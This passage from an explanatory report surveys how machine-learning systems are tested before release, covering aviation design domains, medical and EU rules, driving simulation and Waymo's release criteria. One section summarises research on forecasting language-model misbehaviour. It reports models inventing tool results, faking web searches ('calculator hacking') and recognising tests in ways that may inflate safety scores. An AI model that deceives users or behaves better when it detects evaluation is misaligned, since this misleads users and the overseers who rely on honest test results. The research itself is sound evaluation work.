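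Aviation engineers have adapted the idea to machine learning. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature and rain, and operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude and speed. System health parameters indicate whether the model must handle failures, such as a broken sensor. Each parameter has a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often each value occurs.

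Their worked example is a component that an aircraft uses during take-off. The specification covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component must still handle airfields below sea level, so it has to recognise inputs from them and pass them to another function instead of the model, just as the city passes Vietnamese calls to a human.

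The ranges also show where to test. An edge case has one parameter at its limit. A corner case has several at their limits together, and the model must behave correctly there too if such a case can occur. Some can't, such as an aircraft standing still on a runway at 15,000 feet, because in this example there are no runways that high. For the emergency-call software, a feasible corner case would be a second-language speaker whispering over the worst line the city expects, which a random sample of calls might not include.

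Kaakai and colleagues wrote the paper as groundwork for an industry standard, and they say aviation had no established process for verifying that tests cover a domain of this kind. Engineers can use their scheme to describe the domain and locate its boundaries, but not to determine how many tests are enough.

### From hazards to evidence with AMLAS

A domain description does not by itself produce requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for connecting the two. It combines a process for generating evidence with template arguments for why that evidence shows the component to be acceptably safe.

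The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out how the machine-learning component could contribute to each. Ashmore and colleagues give a simple example of such a derivation. If a self-driving car is to be sold in the UK, its sign-reading model must classify British road signs. Each later stage must produce evidence that the requirement still holds. Hodge and colleagues say independent testers should verify the model before deployment.

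*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. For the emergency-call software, the 93% mark for addresses in Spanish calls would be a performance requirement. A robustness requirement would be that accuracy doesn't fall sharply when the line gets slightly worse. Robustness needs its own tests, because a score on fixed recordings does not show how well the software would do if the recordings were slightly different.

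*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection component for automatic emergency braking. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for that one component. A car maker can justify that much work, but a company like Uber, which runs 20,000 training jobs a month, could not repeat it for each model. It could instead derive the tests once for each use and have an automated gate apply them to every new version.

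### Intended use in US and European rules

The FDA's draft guidance also ties the validation of medical devices to their purpose, defining validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements for "a specific intended use". The maker should describe the users and their training, the setting (a hospital or a home, for example), where the device fits in the clinical workflow, and how much it automates compared with current care.

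These descriptions determine the tests. A device that predicts how a disease will progress may need data that follow patients over time, while one that takes a measurement may need a study of whether it gives the same reading twice. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers that rely on data from foreign patients have to explain how those patients and the medical practice around them compare with patients and practice in the US. The guidance also recommends reporting results separately for subgroups. If a device performs poorly in one subgroup, the maker may have to narrow the population it offers the device to, which is the same step as removing Vietnamese from the city's purpose statement.

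None of this is binding yet. The document has been a draft since January 2025, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put its completion on the agency's second-priority list. It is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale (FDA, 2026).

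The EU's AI Act is binding, although its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 9 requires test thresholds to suit the system's intended purpose, and Article 10 requires the data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system. A supplier that sold the emergency-call software to a European city could not rely on recordings from another country without considering how callers in the city differ.

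The wording of the purpose can determine whether these articles apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch. Software that replaced the call taker would do both, but software that only transcribed calls might fall outside the list.

The duties for systems on that list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027. An earlier proposal would have linked the start to the publication of technical standards. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, legislators dropped that link, so the duties will apply on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late, providers may have no official thresholds and may have to derive their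 own from their purpose statements.

### Narrow purposes and overlooked attributes

A supplier that writes its own purpose statement can write it to suit the tests it expects to pass. Limiting the purpose to "calls in English over clear lines" would remove most of the table. So would "assists the call taker", if the supplier knew that call takers in practice rely on the transcript. The method also needs a purpose, which a general-purpose model may not have.

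Buyers provide some protection, because a city where 40% of calls are in Spanish won't buy English-only software if someone reads the purpose statement before signing the contract. The AI Act provides more, because its definition of intended purpose covers the provider's sales material as well as its instructions for use. A supplier that advertises transcription "for every caller" can't defend itself by pointing to a footnote that limits the software to English. In the US, the FDA's list for 2026 included guidance on general and specific intended use that was still being drafted.

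Narrowing a purpose is often the right decision, as it was for the take-off model, but something has to keep the excluded cases away from the model. The aircraft component has to detect a low airfield and switch to another function. A sentence in a manual does not keep those cases away, so a release criterion should not allow an exclusion that rests on such a sentence alone.

Overlooked attributes are harder to deal with, because everyone involved may be acting in good faith. In Kaakai's example, the take-off specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. If the designers meant to include cargo aircraft, they have missed a requirement and may discover it only in operation, though a monitor can at least detect the excess speed. The problem in the paper's second example is harder to detect. The specification lists altitude and speed but omits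 air temperature, so on a hot day the model receives a combination of altitude and speed that looks normal and gives a response that is wrong for the conditions. Monitoring may never detect this, because a monitor checks only the listed parameters.

A fixed test set would not necessarily have done better. But a random sample from the place of use, unlike a list of attributes, includes conditions that nobody thought to name. If one caller in 20 has an unlisted feature that causes the software to make errors, 400 random calls from the city will include about 20 such callers, and those errors will lower the score. A random sample is less reliable for rare conditions, since a feature that occurs in one call in 1,000 has a 67% chance of being absent from the sample. It therefore makes sense to test on both a random sample, for the unlisted features, and deliberately chosen slices, for the rare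 features that the engineers foresaw.

### Inputs from outside the domain

Even a complete and honest purpose statement can't stop people from calling in a language it doesn't cover, such as Vietnamese. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees may no longer hold when a system leaves its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when this happens.

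Simple input checks catch the cases that engineers listed. The emergency-call software can identify the language in the first few seconds, measure the noise on the line, and hand the call to a human if either is outside the tested range. For unlisted cases, engineers use out-of-distribution detection, methods that estimate whether an input resembles the data a model learned from. One method that Kuwajima's group describe records the patterns of activity inside a trained neural network, then raises an alarm during use if an input produces a pattern far from those recorded. Hodge and colleagues suggest that such detection can serve as an acceptance criterion, which would require a supplier to show that its software both transcribes familiar calls and recognises unfamiliar ones.

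The limits of a model's competence differ from the limits of its stated domain. Hodge's team illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign with enough examples, because the developers tuned its training for the best overall score. A check on the car's location would catch only the Chinese sign, but the detector has to find the other two as well.

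The detector also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of calls from outside the domain and 5% of those inside it. If 50 of 1,000 calls are in Vietnamese, which is outside the domain, the detector flags 45 of them and about 48 of the other 950, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. The city could tolerate that. But if only two calls in 1,000 came from outside the domain, there would be about 28 false alarms for every real one, and call takers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases.

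Detectors cannot find some errors. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The false value is well within the permitted range, and the only remedy they offer is to compare it with an independent source. A detector can miss concept shift in the same way, such as when the city renames a street.

The 90% in this example is also a test result, so it applies only to the kind of calls the supplier tested, which were Vietnamese. Portuguese may be much harder for the detector to distinguish from Spanish than Vietnamese is, and the supplier will not know how many Portuguese calls get through until someone thinks of testing them.

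## The case for testing in simulation

The supplier has no emergency calls in Portuguese, so it cannot measure how often its detector mistakes Portuguese for Spanish. It could wait for real calls, but those callers would be depending on an untested system to get an ambulance. It could instead pay Portuguese speakers to act out emergencies, add sirens and simulate a weak signal in the recordings, and have a result in a few weeks.

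The main argument for simulation is that some situations are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to arrange. Engineers can't safely send a child running in front of a test car to see whether the car stops. In a simulator, they can repeat the event a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and test every new version of the software on the same thousand variations.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long waiting would take. They applied the 3/p rule for runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, and counted each mile as one trial. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the distance required is

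3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles, and it would have to do so without killing anyone. If engineers changed the software in the meantime, they would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

Waymo (2020), a car company, reported just over 20 million self-driving miles on public roads by September 2020. That was about 7% of the distance needed, and a trained operator was on board for all but 74,000 of those miles. A company has to release its cars before it can collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

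Simulated miles are cheap, so a company could run 275 million of them and record no deaths. But this would prove only that deaths are rare in the simulator. Whether the result holds on the road depends on which situations the engineers chose and how accurately the simulator reproduces cars, sensors and people.

### Building and scoring driving scenarios

Most driving is uneventful, so simulating ordinary miles tests very little per hour of computing. Engineers instead build scenarios, short situations that each test a particular skill. Waymo takes some from recordings of public roads and others from closed test courses, and creates the rest from scratch. Its collision-avoidance tests include thousands of scenarios in which the car must brake or swerve immediately. The ideas for many of these came from crash databases and studies of ordinary drivers.

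Engineers can create many test scenarios from one recording by turning its fixed values into parameters. Suppose a test car recorded a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The engineers can vary the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the pedestrian's walking speed and the light. Combining five values for each of the first three parameters with three for the light gives 375 scenarios.

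In some of these scenarios no driver could avoid a collision, so every system would fail a rule that the car must never hit anyone. Waymo instead compares its software with a simulated reference driver, whose reaction time, steering and braking come from data on how people drive. In an invented example, the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and slows by 7 metres per second every second once it brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the distance it needs to stop is

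v·t + v²/(2a).

A reference driver who reacts after one second needs 26.2 metres. Software that reacts after half a second needs 19.5.

| Pedestrian appears at | Reference driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 35 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 25 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 15 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 28 mph | Hits the pedestrian at 18 mph |

The software does at least as well as the reference driver in every row, although it still hits the pedestrian in the last. But a company could make its software look good by assuming that the reference driver reacts slowly, and outsiders cannot check Waymo's assumptions because it keeps its scenarios and metrics secret.

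The people in a recording reacted to the original car, so they can't respond to what new software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, a cyclist who was following that car will ride into the back of the simulated one. Engineers call this kind of replay open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the simulated road users respond to the car, which requires a model of how people behave. Waymo uses two kinds of model, one that predicts a single reaction and one that covers a range of likely reactions.

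Scenario tests show whether the software can handle situations that someone selected. Waymo also runs "simulated deployments" to estimate how often the software would crash across a whole service area. One method replays old driving logs with the new software in control, and is fast enough for individual developers to run themselves. The other puts the new software on public roads with a trained operator and simulates only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The second method is slower, but its results are more believable because almost all of the driving is real. Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own for deciding that a system is ready.

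### Testing the simulator

A simulator is also a model, so it needs its own release criterion. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help to steer and brake a car under a driver's supervision. One of its annexes lists five properties for judging a simulator: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the necessary training, and whether it suits the planned tests.

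The manufacturer first states what the simulator is for and what it assumes. It then checks the code for errors and searches for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. Next, engineers run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to find out which ones matter most. Grip is one of these in the pedestrian example. When the pedestrian appears at 25 metres, the software stops the vehicle with 5.5 metres to spare on a road that allows a deceleration of 7 m/s². If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the vehicle stops with 0.3 metres to spare, and at 4.9 m/s² it hits the pedestrian, so engineers could not rely on the result if they had guessed the grip.

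Next, the manufacturer validates the simulator against reality by running the same scenarios in the simulator and with a real car, and comparing measurements such as how often the system detects an object and when it begins to brake. The results must agree within a tolerance. Finally, the manufacturer estimates how far the remaining uncertainties could change the simulator's results, and adds a safety margin. For example, if simulated stopping distances can be wrong by two metres, a car that stops one metre short of a pedestrian in the simulator does not pass.

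The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the test in question, because UNECE gives no number. Most of the annex is recommendations, and the depth of the assessment depends on how much harm an error could do and how much the simulator influences the design. An assessor may audit the documents, run the simulator and ask for repeat tests if its results do not match the physical ones. However, the annex advises assessors not to substitute their own judgement for the manufacturer's on the competence of its staff.

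The hardest requirement is that comparing a simulator with reality should give confidence in scenarios the comparison didn't cover. Engineers can compare simulated and real braking on a test track as often as they like, but they most need the simulator for crashes they can't stage, and they have no measurements of those to check it against.

Simulation will matter more under the rules for self-driving cars that a UN forum approved in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. One part of the rules, a draft regulation on approving these vehicles, will count as adopted six months after the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

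The new draft rules do not specify how accurate a simulator must be. They rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Two companies that sell simulation tools, and so stand to gain from the rules, have described them in more detail. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that the draft sets no level of fidelity and requires only quality in proportion to the risk. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors will judge the coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests together, so evidence from one can fill a gap in another.

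### Replaying conversations before a release

Conversations are text, and developers of language models already have millions of real ones, so they can simulate use without simulating physics. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these conversations. OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of prompts that people wrote or selected because they were difficult. These tests can show whether a model fails in difficult cases, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. They also miss faults that nobody thought of, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

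The method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader that recognises each kind, and count how often each occurs. If 20 answers in 100,000 show a behaviour, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
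5. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

In the last step, OpenAI tests the simulation itself by comparing its results with those from real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and nine were mainly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

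Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers nine kinds of forbidden content. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

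These percentages stand for 12 and 7 of 13 cases. The simulation was right in every case that the difficult prompts got right, so its lead comes from only five cases. Three of those concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no unsafe answers from any version and so did not predict a direction of change, which is a weakness in the older test. Selecting the 13 cases also requires knowing which rates changed, which a company learns only after release. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

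The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairings of a behaviour with a release, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table gives four of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
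| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating "facts" it has reason to think untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The rate tripled, and a developer who saw the forecast before release could have looked for the cause.

### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would beat a simple baseline, which assumes that every rate stays the same as with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did not beat the baseline's average score, partly because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer for 8 of them.

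OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release, and a second in April, after the release. By then it had improved the simulation, but the researchers had not yet seen the real rates. The first set did not beat either rival method by a statistically significant margin. The second clearly beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts, but the researchers then corrected an error that had made those forecasts look worse than they were. The corrected result was only just significant, and Williams and colleagues no longer treat it as confirmation.

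The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the test answers and the software that serves real users.

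The automated audit did better with the same behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it was there.

The sample also excludes a great deal of use: temporary chats, every conversation with an attached file, and all use by business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A law firm that uploads contracts can therefore learn little from these forecasts.

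Tools add a further difficulty. A model that works as an agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and a developer can't let an untested model change real ones. OpenAI therefore has a second language model make up the results of the commands. In a test on programming work by OpenAI's own staff, a GPT-5.4 judge had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

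Simulation is still likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The GPT-5.4 study used about 700,000 conversations, and OpenAI calculated that it could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000, assuming the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times. A fault just below that rate would still occur more than 280 times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. Developers could oversample risky conversations and correct for this afterwards, but old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a fault in a new ability.

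### Testing with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so an outside auditor could not repeat this work. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations.

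On average, the forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use such results to decide which behaviours to examine first, but not to enforce a limit on the misbehaviour rate, such as 20 per 100,000.

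Graders use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to recognise deception, but auditors usually can't read it. Without it, the average error for deceptive behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies, because its conversations came from users of older OpenAI models.

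### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also gives a model less reason to think it is being tested than written tests do. Recognising a test, known as evaluation awareness, may lead a model to behave better than it otherwise would. Its safety score would then overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 work through traditional tests of mathematics, programming, cheating and scheming. They then gave the transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from a test or real use. The copies classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they misjudged came from people trying out the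 model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought. In tests of cheating and scheming, the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It stated that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated deployment, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

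These figures do not show how much the model's behavior changed. A second grader judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the traditional tests than in the simulation, but the study did not measure how many failures the tests missed as a result. Basing a release criterion on these tests still means assuming that the model would act the same way without signs that it was being tested.

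In ordinary traffic, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated in 10.3 of every 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the rate fell to 2.2, close to the forecast of 2.7. GPT-5.4 may infer less often that it is being tested, or it may only write that inference down less often. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, and graders that read the chain of thought would then miss both evaluation awareness and deception.

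### Simulation as a screen before live trials

A company that uses a simulation only to choose which versions to test live does not need it to forecast exact rates. Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation this way for the software agents that answer its Brazilian customers' questions about their cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Two of its authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

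A language model plays the customer and responds to the agent. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or order a new card, the simulator intercepts the request and returns an invented but consistent result. The team states in advance what a change should improve and what result would justify a live trial. It then runs the old and new versions against simulated customers. If the new version meets the criterion, the team runs a live A/B test, in which some real customers get the new version and others get the old one.

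The simulated customers are not very lifelike. 89% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total, but only 22% of the simulated ones did. Seven of the bank's experts read a mixture of real and simulated conversations and identified 70% of the simulated ones.

To find out whether this mattered, the team compared simulated and real failure rates for four versions of an agent that the bank had already released. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. A simpler simulator, in which a language model received similar information but no detailed plan for each conversation, ranked the best version last. A simulator can therefore produce realistic-sounding customers and still rank versions wrongly, so a company that uses one to screen new versions needs to check its rankings against versions whose real performance it knows. The team's comparison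 is limited evidence because it covered only four versions.

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a replacement agent that handled a wider range of requests. The chosen version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. In the live test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. The bank's satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.69 points. But the live test compared the new agent with the old one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from simulation.

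The team also used the simulator to look for a different language model to run the agent. It tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, far more than it could have tried on customers. The model it selected, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, was better than the existing one at completing conversations but much worse at retrieving information, failing 35.2% of the time compared with 2.4%. The team reduced these failures by rewriting the instructions before any customer used the new model. In the live test, the share of customers who didn't need human help rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

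Development also sped up, from an average of 21.2 days per version for the old agent to 4.4 days for the new one, although the team had also gained experience by then. Nubank gave live trials only to versions that had passed the screen, so the study does not show how many good versions the screen rejected.

Screening in simulation also doesn't test the bank's own systems. The simulator generates the result of every request to order a card, so an agent can pass all its simulated conversations and still fail with customers if the real ordering system is slow or rejects the request.

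## The case for weighing all the evidence and releasing in stages

Before the emergency-call software goes live, its supplier may have a score on held-out recordings, error counts for each slice and results from simulated calls. But the recordings contain no Portuguese, the slices cover only the attributes that engineers listed, and the simulated calls never pass through the city's own telephone exchange. The results may also conflict. If the software passes on every slice but does badly with simulated callers who whisper, someone has to decide how much weight to give the whispered calls.

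People who favour weighing all the evidence argue that different kinds of test catch faults that the others miss. If three tests each have a 40% chance of missing a serious fault, and they miss faults for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time.

They also argue that a release can be partial. A city that takes 1,000 emergency calls a day could give the software to every desk, to none, or to one desk that takes 50 of those calls. If wrong addresses reach the dispatcher on 2% of calls instead of the permitted 0.7%, a full release sends 20 ambulances a day to the wrong place, while a release to one desk sends one. Releasing to one desk also provides evidence that no earlier test could, such as whether call takers still correct the transcript in their third month of using the software.

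### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published a detailed version of this approach for its driverless taxis. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo's Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list the twelve criteria the company uses to judge whether a new version is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before making safety-relevant software updates, moving into new areas or changing vehicles.

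| What the criteria measure | Criteria | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and known faults | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management | Whether engineers have found the hazards, ranked them by likely harm and dealt with the serious ones |
| Collisions | Collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, vulnerable road user interactions, high severity assessment | Comparison with human drivers or set targets, and study of individual events |
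| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress, rules of the road compliance | Rates of improper stops, strandings and broken traffic rules |
| Operation after release | Field safety | Whether the company can notice new dangers and act on them |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work rather than the car's driving. Under risk management, for instance, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which someone must review and approve within a time limit. The paper does not include any of Waymo's numerical targets.

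Waymo's collision avoidance testing compares the software with a reference driver such as NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. Each scenario counts for the software, against it or neither way, depending on which of the two avoids the collision or causes the milder injury. Waymo scores scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum, so a dozen good results could outweigh three scenarios in which the software hits someone the reference driver would have avoided. That is one reason to have separate criteria for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and for severe collisions, where analysts examine notable events one by one.

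Predicted collision risk is a rate per million miles, broken down by severity and compared with a human rate that Waymo has adjusted to make the comparison fair. It counts both real collisions and those that simulation suggests would have happened. As an invented example, suppose the software has three predicted collisions in two million miles, or 1.5 per million. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.9 per million, so if comparable human drivers have five per million, the software is probably better. Serious collisions are harder to assess because they are rarer. If humans have 0.2 per million miles and the software has had none, its upper limit is still 1.5, more than seven times the human rate. It would take 15 million miles without a serious collision to bring the limit down to 0.2. Until then, the evidence on serious collisions has to come mostly from chosen scenarios.

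Field safety is an unusual release criterion because it concerns what happens after release. Waymo monitors its fleet for sources of harm that it has not already found and accepted, reviews the monitoring programme at regular intervals, and can suspend all or part of the service. Under this criterion, a company with weak monitoring would have a reason to delay a release even if its car drove well.

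New criteria are usually informative at first, so managers see the results but don't have to act on them. A criterion joins the formal review only after a "graduation process". This gives engineers time to learn whether the new measure is reliable, but until then a bad result carries less weight.

### Who decides, and what they decide

Three groups at Waymo share the release decision. Each assessment method has an owner, a specialist who proposes targets for it and reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the result.

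The Safety Board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation begins so that, as with fixed pass marks, nobody can choose a target after seeing the score. But missing a target does not automatically block a release. Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve results together in a qualitative judgement, and Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number.

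If the Board approves a version, it also decides how to release it. Its controls include the operational design domain, the speed of the rollout and the maximum mileage for the whole fleet. For example, it might allow light fog but exclude dense fog until there is more evidence. The rollout proceeds in phases across the fleet and in each area, following a plan written beforehand. The mileage cap limits the expected number of collisions, which is the collision rate multiplied by the miles driven.

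The fourth control is how Waymo divides the mileage between cities. One city may get much heavier rain than another even when the rain in both is within the permitted range. Suppose Waymo expects one collision per million miles in both cities, but the plausible range is 0.8 to 1.2 in the first and 0.3 to 3 in the second, where it has less experience. If it divides five million miles equally, the upper ends of the two ranges imply 10.5 collisions. If it drives 4.5 million miles in the first city and half a million in the second, they imply 6.9. The best estimate is five collisions either way, but the uneven split narrows the range of plausible totals by more than half.

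### The structure of a safety case

A committee weighing many kinds of evidence can easily lose track of what each piece is supposed to prove. A safety case makes the purpose of each piece explicit by breaking a general claim of safety into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) traces the method to several older industries, which often carried out such analyses only after a disaster.

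The table gives a fragment of a safety case for the emergency-call software, limited to ordinary calls.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A. A wrong address reaches the dispatcher in at most 0.7% of calls, whatever language the caller speaks | Claims B, C and D together |
| B. The software gets the address wrong in at most 7% of English calls and 7% of Spanish calls | At most 19 errors in 400 test calls in each language |
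| C. Call takers correct nine out of ten wrong addresses | A trial with call takers |
| D. Calls in other languages go to a human without a transcript | The language detector flags 90% of Vietnamese test calls |

For English and Spanish, the argument is that one-tenth of 7% is 0.7%. It fails for Vietnamese because the detector misses one Vietnamese call in ten, and the software then transcribes a language it does not support. If the software gets all of those addresses wrong and call takers correct nine out of ten, a wrong address would reach the dispatcher in 1% of Vietnamese calls, and claim A would be false. For claim A to be true, the detector would have to flag at least 93% of Vietnamese calls. No test failed, and the fault appears only when someone writes down how the results fit together.

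A reviewer could also challenge claim C, because the trial may have lasted only a few weeks. The supplier could answer by promising a monthly audit of their corrections, but the safety case would then depend on the audit taking place.

Vehicle standards define terms for the parts of such an argument. The 0.7% limit is an acceptance criterion, a condition that represents the absence of unreasonable risk. The limit of 19 errors in 400 calls is a validation target, a value that helps show that the criterion is met. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place, which here comes from wrong addresses that call takers fail to notice. The standards define a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so someone has to decide that 0.7% is acceptable, and engineers cannot derive that limit from test data.

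### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for self-driving vehicles that are built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, one for each of two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and their text is a draft regulation open to objections until the end of January 2027. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, whose text is called a Global Technical Regulation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in that agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into national law, and must give reasons if it cannot.

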